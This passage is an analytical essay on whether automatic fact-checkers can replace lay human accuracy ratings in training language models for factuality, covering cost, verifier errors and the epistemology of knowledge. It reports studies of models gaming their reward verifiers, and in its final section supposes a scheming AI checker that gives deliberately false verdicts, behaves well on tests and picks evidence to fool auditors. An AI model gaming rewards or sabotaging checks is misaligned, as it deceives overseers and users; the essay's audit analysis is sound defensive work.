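The reward rises from 64 to 92, but the number of correct answers rises by only two. The checker is unchanged, yet its accuracy falls from 96 to 70 per cent.

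Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in real training runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should include, and a language model called the verifier decided which criteria the answer met. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and the researchers counted how many all three rejected.

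| Verifier and subject | Wrongly credited before training, share of all criteria | Rejected by the panel, share of newly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39% rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit was undeserved with the weaker verifier, compared with around a fifth with the stronger one.

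The two percentage columns aren't directly comparable. Newly credited criteria include those that the verifier accepts by chance after rejecting them earlier, so this group would contain many errors even if the model did not exploit the verifier. The rise from 39 to 65 per cent is therefore better evidence of exploitation than either figure alone. The researchers also ran each main setting only once, and their reference panel consisted of models that may share some of the verifiers' mistakes.

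In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a small model to explain decisions made under rules written as computer code. They used deliberately damaged verifiers for the training, and a separate program that could score every answer exactly. Training with one verifier that gave credit too easily lowered the true score in every repeat, significantly in most, and a second such verifier did more damage. If the same holds for factuality, the binary reward is more vulnerable to invented claims than VeriScore is, because the binary reward accepts anything the evidence doesn't contradict.

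Neither experiment used a checker that looks up evidence, which may be harder to fool. The best human test of such a checker is in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). Katherine Tian and others trained models on pairs of answers ranked by FActScore, then people hired through Prolific counted the errors in answers from the trained model and a comparison model.

| Subject | Accuracy according to people | FActScore |
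|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58.2% → 84.6% | 66.9% → 92.1% |
| Medical questions | 66.2% → 83.8% | 53.4% → 80.6% |

If the model had mainly learned to exploit FActScore, people would have found a much smaller improvement than FActScore did. For biographies, the two gains were almost the same. For medical questions, FActScore measured a gain of 27 points and people found a gain of 18, so some of the improvement FActScore measured may not have been real.

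The result is encouraging, but the model learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the checker than a model that receives new rewards throughout training. Lay raters also checked its answers, and they tend to miss errors in convincing ones. Researchers could settle the question for current methods by training a model online against a search-based checker and having professional fact-checkers judge the results. Chen and colleagues at Meta did this training without the human check, and they acknowledge that their model may have adapted to the checker's quirks.

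The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is another reason for caution. None of the five methods significantly beat the untrained model on any of four tests, except for two results on long answers. The researchers gave Meta's method, one of the five, only a tenth of the published training, so they can't rule out that the full version works.

### Noticing when the checker is wrong

The training reward can't be used to detect whether a model is exploiting the verifier, because exploitation raises the reward. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the verifier's score kept rising until the end, while the panel's score peaked earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

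Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When this gap stopped shrinking, the panel's score had usually stopped improving too. Within each run, the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.91. But this method needs a list of what a good answer should contain, which a factuality checker doesn't have.

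For factuality, the simplest safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the claims that the checker accepts. If 10 per cent of accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about three percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.029

One sample would cost $3,000 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three professional annotators. A developer could take five samples during training for $15,000 and see whether the share of accepted errors rises. The people who judge these samples should be better than the checker at spotting errors, so lay raters are a poor choice for most subjects.

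Checking accepted claims one by one still wouldn't catch a model that fills its answers with true statements about something else. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of the biographies from their version of Meta's model. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that produced long answers. The people who check samples therefore need to see the question and the whole answer.

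### Four claims

A public figure's date of birth meets all four conditions, so the checker can work alone. Reliable sources usually record the date, a checker can compare two dates more consistently than a tired rater, and anybody can verify the result. The main risks are two people with the same name and sources that disagree by a day or a year, so the developer should require a match on identity and skip the claim if good sources conflict. Training could also push the model towards a vaguer answer, such as "born in the 1950s", which a reward for detail would discourage.

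A recent local event with no online record fails the second condition. Suppose a model says that a village hall closed last Tuesday after a burst pipe. VeriScore would count the claim as unsupported, while the binary reward would accept it. Ordinary lay raters can't do better, because their searches also find nothing. Somebody who lives in the village could say whether the hall closed, but few raters have that kind of knowledge.

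Routing by confidence might not send this claim to a person, because a checker can assign high confidence to a verdict of "not enough information". The developer should route it by verdict instead and, if the claim belongs to a small test set, ask local people about it. In training, where that is impractical, the reward could depend on whether the model states that it can't confirm the event. That discourages the model from inventing local news, without anybody having to find out what happened to the hall.

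More searching won't produce a single verdict on the main cause of a disputed historical event. If a model says German ambition was the main cause of the First World War, a checker may find respectable sources on both sides. Counting pages would measure which view is more common online, and lay raters would vote for the view they find more familiar.

The developer can split the task here. An automatic checker can verify that a particular historian made a particular argument, and raters with some knowledge of history, helped by search results and quotes, can judge whether the answer presents the disagreement fairly. Leaving that judgement to an automatic checker looks risky, because about one in six of the undeserved credits in the rubric experiment went to answers that made the main point but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

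A drug dose whose guideline has changed is the most dangerous of the four, because the checker may find plenty of evidence for the wrong answer. Old pages may outnumber new ones, and a checker that uses pages saved before the change will keep rewarding the old dose. The checker's confidence could be close to 100 per cent, so routing by confidence wouldn't help. A lay rater who searched would probably find the same old pages.

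The developer should send every claim about doses to a checker that uses only the current guideline from the responsible authority, and have a pharmacist or doctor review a sample. When the guideline changes, the developer should update the evidence for every training question that depends on it, or remove the question. Even then, a model that learned the old dose may repeat it from memory, so it is safer to train the model to look up doses than to recall them.

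### Cost, speed and scale

How much money checkers save depends on how thorough they are. The table estimates the cost of judging 16,000 answers, the number in Meta's training run, if each has ten sentences and 40 claims. The lay estimate assumes 25 ratings an hour, the rate in the DeepMind study, and pay of $17 an hour, the middle of the range that Tian's team paid. The other rows use the prices reported in the FActScore, BAFE and DeepFact studies.

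| Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| BAFE | $1,100 |
| SAFE | $7,800 |
| One fact-checker per answer, using Wikipedia | $64,000 |
| One lay rating per sentence | $108,000 |
| DeepFact-Eval, claims in groups of ten | $134,000 |
| Five lay ratings per sentence | $540,000 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $742,000 |

These prices come from different years and kinds of text, so only the large differences are informative. The fact-checkers look cheap because they had only one Wikipedia page to read and somebody had already separated the claims. Still, automatic checkers that use Wikipedia or search snippets cost far less than people, while one that reads research papers can cost more than lay raters.

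Automatic checking has a clearer advantage in speed. A lay rater takes over two minutes per sentence, while Meta's checker takes under five seconds for a whole answer, so even a large crowd of raters would slow down online training.

RLHF avoids most of this delay and cost, because a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements scores the training answers. But the reward model usually can't look anything up, so it may learn what people tend to believe without learning which claims the evidence supports.

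Developers can do the same with an expensive checker. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained small classifiers called probes to predict a web-searching grader's verdicts from a model's internal activity. Using these probes as the reward was about 90 times cheaper than using the grader. The researchers report 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, but the trained model itself accounted for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. The rest came from a system that detected doubtful claims as the model wrote and prompted it to reconsider them. The probes will reproduce the grader's mistakes, so developers still need human checks.

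Better engineering could also make full checking more efficient. Checking the whole answer in one pass made the binary reward two to four times faster than VeriScore. *EAVer* (2026) reports that claim-by-claim checkers often retrieve the same pages for different claims in one answer, so reusing evidence should avoid some searches.

### Sounding right and shared blind spots

The best argument against lay ratings is that they reward answers for sounding right. Even if the experiment by Wen and colleagues is weak evidence about well-designed RLHF, a developer has no reason to use a reward with this weakness when a checker could look up the facts.

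But an automatic reward can teach the same habit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions whose reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

An accurate verifier doesn't prevent this if the reward is for the wrong things. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel work without the rubric and compare answers from before and after training. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little depended on whether the content was true. Replacing lay raters therefore helps only if the new reward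 is based on comparing claims with evidence.

Defenders of lay ratings can reply that a single checker passes the same errors to every model trained with it. Lay raters' mistakes partly cancel out, but a checker that relies on an incorrect page will reward every model that repeats the page's error. If several developers use the same checker, comparing their models won't reveal the error.

A second checker would help only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but their errors fell into the same categories in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or matched its topic but missed the exact point, and both read in things that the answers didn't state. But these categories are broad, and two checkers can make the same kind of error on different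 claims. Godbole and Jia found that two checkers with almost equal scores often flagged different claims.

Suppose a checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and lay raters accept 40 per cent. If their mistakes are independent and both must accept a claim, only 4 per cent of false claims get through. This is the best argument on accuracy grounds for keeping lay raters as a second test, even when they are much worse than the checker. Jain and colleagues also suggest that a combination of people and AI may be harder to exploit than either alone.

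If an automatic checker approves 10 per cent of false claims, adding a second checker with the same error rate and requiring both to approve would cut that share to 1 per cent if their errors were independent, at far lower cost than lay ratings. The second checker should use a different underlying model and different sources to get closer to independence, because the benefit disappears if the same web page misleads both. Requiring two approvals also rejects more true claims.

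## What is lost when lay judgement is removed

A second checker can catch some of the errors that lay raters would have caught, but an accuracy rating can reflect more than whether a claim is true. A rater might mark "the first librarian kept a canary" as accurate whether she found evidence for it, merely found nothing against it, thought nobody would make up such a detail, or thought it hardly mattered, and the rating doesn't show which.

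How much a developer loses by dropping lay ratings depends partly on how people decide that something is known. They may apply a standard that most people share, though sometimes badly, or they may rely on cues that change from case to case, such as a confident tone or the speaker's apparent motives.

### Evidence for a shared standard

On the traditional philosophical account, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she has good reason to believe it. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but look more like luck than knowledge. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) uses a case like these. Paul's wife is late home, and a hospital tells him it has admitted a woman with her name. The patient is somebody else, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital after a heart attack. Paul reasonably and correctly believes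 that his wife is in hospital, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know it.

A checker can be right by luck in the same way. For example, it might mark the claim that the Marlow Street library opened in 1911 as supported because it found a page about another Marlow Street library that opened in the same year. The claim is true, but the page is no evidence for it.

In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that most of their East Asian and South Asian participants said such characters had knowledge, but each group had only 23 people. Machery and colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. When asked whether the character knew, about two-thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said yes. When people had to choose between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", 65 to 95 per cent chose the second, depending on the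 country and the story.

The researchers suggested that a basic way of thinking about knowledge may be innate and universal. But they kept only 245 of the 521 participants in their final sample and excluded people who thought a character's belief was unjustified, which hides any disagreement about what counts as a good reason.

In a larger follow-up, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues said the earlier suggestion may have been premature. They collected answers at 24 sites in 17 languages. When asked simply whether Paul knew, people in more than a dozen places were more likely than French participants to say no. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to say no.

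Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to say that a character knew something in an ordinary case than in one where the character was right by luck. The effect varied in size between the three stories, and the researchers suggest that details unrelated to knowledge, such as who the character is, may affect the judgements.

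### Evidence that people follow other cues

Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Justified True Belief revisited*, found that the strongest cue people used in judging whether someone knew something was how convinced that person was. They showed 1,295 Americans short descriptions of a man called Steve, who had heard a scientific claim. The descriptions varied his evidence, whether the claim was true, and whether he was confident or uncertain about it. Participants then said whether Steve knew it. The table gives some of the estimates.

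| Steve | The claim | His evidence | Share who say he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | True | Weak scientific evidence | 74% |
| Confident | False | Any kind | 47–50% |
| Uncertain | True | Strong scientific evidence | 31% |
| Uncertain | True | Other people's opinions | 21–25% |

On average, replacing confidence with uncertainty lowered the share by 42 percentage points, while making the claim false lowered it by 18. The quality of the evidence made little or no difference. The results were similar for a claim about astrophysics and one about climate change, so politics doesn't explain them.

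The low figures for an uncertain Steve don't conflict much with the traditional account, which requires belief. Surprisingly, about half of the participants said he knew something false. Some may have used "know" loosely to mean "feel sure", as the Bengali speakers perhaps did with the plain question. Fischer and colleagues didn't give participants the choice between knowing and only feeling that one knows.

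Judging whether Steve knows something also differs from judging whether a chatbot's claim is accurate. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to the rater's, showing people factual claims alongside the truth. Boston College, where some of the researchers work, reports that even people who knew exactly how accurate a claim was called it true or false partly based on what they thought its source intended.

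Gerken, in *On Folk Epistemology*, argues that people judge knowledge using mental shortcuts that lead to systematic mistakes. One of these mistakes, which he describes on OUPblog, is focal bias. When somebody mentions a possible error, people treat it as relevant even if it isn't. If he is right, a far-fetched objection in an AI-written critique could make a rater doubt a sound claim. Gerken holds that the real standard for knowledge stays fixed while people's judgements shift, but *Knowledge judgements and cognitive psychology* (2020) argues that he can't use psychology to defend this view in the way he tries to.

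### What this means for dropping the ratings

If people do share a standard, a checker that departs from it labels answers "accurate" in a sense that readers don't mean. But researchers could work out the standard and write it into the checker's instructions, which would make the loss temporary. For example, to avoid verdicts that are right only by luck, the checker would have to confirm that a page is about the right library before using it.

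If lay raters follow changing cues, their ratings are less worth keeping, and dropping them removes the influence of a confident tone. But nobody could write such judgements into instructions, so dropping the ratings would also lose anything useful in them.

In these studies, most people reject lucky truths when a question makes them think about the difference, but other cues have more influence when the question is plain. Developers usually ask plain questions, so the ratings they collect probably depend heavily on those cues. They could instead ask whether a claim is true or only sounds true, although none of these studies tested that on chatbot answers.

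### When it is reasonable to defer

Social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from each other, offers a good argument for leaving lay raters out. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, if she has good reason to think an expert has it. His examples include a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Someone who insists on judging everything for herself may therefore be less rational than someone who defers. A rater who overrules a better-informed checker after two minutes of searching could be making this mistake.

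But deferring to an expert is reasonable only if we have good reason to trust them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree. The table applies them to checkers.

| Evidence about an expert | Equivalent for a checker |
|---|---|
| How well the expert argues and answers objections | The explanations it gives for its verdicts |
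| Whether other experts agree | The verdicts of other checkers |
| Credentials and assessments by other experts | Tests by independent fact-checkers |
| Interests and biases | Whether its developer also made the model it scores |
| Track record | Its past verdicts on claims that anybody can now verify |

Explanations are risky evidence because they led raters in the DeepMind study to make mistakes. Goldman also warns that agreement between experts adds little if one is repeating the other. Agreement between two checkers that read the same page adds little for the same reason.

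He thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a developer could publish a checker's verdicts on recent local events and compare them with what newspapers later reported. People could then judge the checker without rating thousands of claims. This would work only if developers published such evidence, which OpenAI didn't do in its 2026 system cards.

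### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The librarian's family remembers the canary, but no checker can find a page about it. Lay raters may know such facts from their lives outside the web, but the right person is almost never on the panel. If one potential rater in a thousand knows about the canary, a panel of five includes such a person about 0.5 per cent of the time, and even then the other four can outvote her under majority voting.

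The case for lay raters is stronger when an experience is common but poorly documented. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker discusses women's experience of sexual harassment at a time when there was no term for it. Many women could have described it, but a checker limited to the documents of the time would have found little about it. A panel that included several of these women could have recognised a true description.

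Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than she deserves. One of her examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. A checker that relies on Wikipedia can have a similar effect without being prejudiced in this sense, because the gaps in Wikipedia's coverage will tend to make it reject more true claims about women and people of colour.

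Adding lay raters is a weak remedy, because they are usually strangers to the people concerned and may share the jury's prejudice. Letting people with first-hand knowledge submit signed and dated statements would help more, because others could inspect and challenge them, which they can't do with a rater's private memory. A developer could also include oral histories and patients' accounts among the sources, since a strict list of official sites excludes even experiences that people have written down.

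### Losses that other jobs for people would prevent

People often know which mistakes would matter to them. Factual precision ignores this unless the developer gives important claims more weight:

weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all checked claims

Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims and only the dose is wrong. With equal weights, it scores 90 per cent. If the dose has a weight of 10 and every other claim has a weight of 1, it scores 9/19, or 47 per cent. People can set the weights while a checker judges the claims, so preventing this loss doesn't require lay accuracy ratings. However, patients may not realise which details are dangerous, so doctors should help to set the weights for medical answers. The labels for main and supplementary claims in JSFactCheckBench could serve as a simple basis for these weights.

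A true answer can also mislead. Suppose a user asks how to reach a town by train, and the model replies that the station opened in 1890, has two platforms and is five minutes from the market square. Every claim is true, but the last train ran in 1964. The answer has a factual precision of 100 per cent, and a rater who doesn't know about the closure would probably pass it too.

Lay people would be more useful here as readers than as judges of accuracy. A developer could show them the answer and ask whether they could travel there by train. A checker could then compare their replies with the timetable. Experts would be less suitable because the test is meant to show what ordinary readers conclude, and experts might already know that the line had closed. Ratings of usefulness and clarity could catch the related fault of leaving out what the user wanted to know.

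Another concern is that the public should have some say over what counts as accurate on disputed questions. Lay ratings give it very little. Neither InstructGPT's contractors nor the raters in the DeepMind study represented the public, and both groups followed the developer's instructions. Community Notes comes closest to giving the public a say.

Giving people a say over the rules could also reveal views that ratings miss. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) studied 17 populations in 11 countries. When people read about a character's evidence and judged whether the character knew something, their answers showed no sign that they demanded more evidence when more was at stake. But when asked how much evidence the character would need to gather, they did ask for more in high-stakes cases. The same pattern appeared across cultures.

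A developer who collects only accuracy ratings could miss the widely held view that a claim about a drug dose needs better evidence than a claim about a canary. Members of the public could express that view by helping to decide which sources count and how many sources a claim needs. They would set only the rules for evidence, because a vote can't settle a factual question such as what caused the First World War.

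A developer could let users challenge individual verdicts by submitting evidence to an auditor, as models did in the DeepFact study, and could publish the reasons for each decision. Auditors should judge appeals by their evidence rather than their number, because a company or campaign group could easily send hundreds of complaints about a true claim.

Nobody outside the company sees most of the answers produced in training, so nobody outside can appeal the checker's verdicts on them. A successful appeal therefore has to change the sources or instructions that the checker uses, or the next training run will reward the same mistake. Even then, appeals will cover only errors that somebody noticed and cared enough to report.

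### Losses that would remain

Without lay accuracy ratings, a developer loses a second judgement of whether each claim is true, one that is partly independent of the checker. Rating usefulness or choosing sources doesn't replace that judgement. The loss may be small, because raters often find the same pages as the checker. If a checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and raters accept 80 per cent of those, removing the ratings raises the share of false claims that get through from 8 to 10 per cent.

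The best argument against keeping lay raters as an independent check is that a researcher who phones the library or visits an archive is more independent of the automatic checker than a lay rater who repeats its search. Researchers cost far more per claim, so they would suit a small sample better than everyday scoring.

Raters in the DeepMind study seem to have got better with practice, so a developer who dismisses them may have to rely on new, less practised people when a checker fails in an unfamiliar way. A small permanent audit team could preserve the skill by regularly judging claims without seeing the checker's verdict.

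The wider public would lose little practice in judging accuracy, because few people work as raters. Showing users ready-made verdicts could have a larger effect. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who received explanations opened less of the evidence. That could happen whether or not lay ratings were used to train the model.

### DeepMind's reasons for keeping people involved

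Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better overall, and give three reasons: capabilities, values and trust.

The capabilities argument for keeping human judgement is that people may retain some knowledge and skills that AI lacks, and that an AI system may do unexpectedly badly on certain problems. Developers can test this for each new checker. People improved accuracy on sentences where the DeepMind checker had low confidence, but GPT-5-mini was already far more accurate than people on SimpleQA Verified. Where people do help, they may need to be specialists, such as archivists or pharmacists. Jain and colleagues also warn that reliable expert labels will become harder to collect as AI improves. Developers could eventually be unable to tell whether people still add anything.

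On values, the researchers argue that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. Those preferences change over time, so AI systems will have to keep consulting people about new situations. This argument is convincing for preferences but doesn't extend to ordinary facts, such as the library's opening in 1911, which don't depend on what people prefer.

Values affect the scoring rules, such as whether unsettled claims count as wrong. Choosing such a rule means deciding whether it is worse to reject true claims or to accept false ones. People should make that choice, but they can do so without rating every claim. Jain and colleagues expect that even if AI did all the rating, people could write the rules for the AI raters or help to train and evaluate them.

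Trust is the best reason given for keeping people in accuracy scoring itself. A future AI rater might scheme, secretly pursuing its own aims and deliberately giving false verdicts. People can do this too, but societies have much more experience guarding against it in people. The argument holds even if the AI rater has beaten people on every test so far, because a scheming system could behave well on tests.

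Lay raters would be a weak defence, however, since such a checker could choose evidence that misleads them. Random audits can also miss rare sabotage. If one accepted claim in a thousand is a deliberate error, the chance that a sample of 400 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 33 per cent

Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require auditing about 3,000 claims, which would cost about $22,500 at the price Niwa and colleagues paid. The auditors would still have to recognise the error. A developer could raise the chance further by sampling more heavily where false verdicts would benefit the AI system or its maker, such as claims about the safety record of either. The auditors should also find their own evidence, because a dishonest checker could leave out the page that shows its verdict is false.
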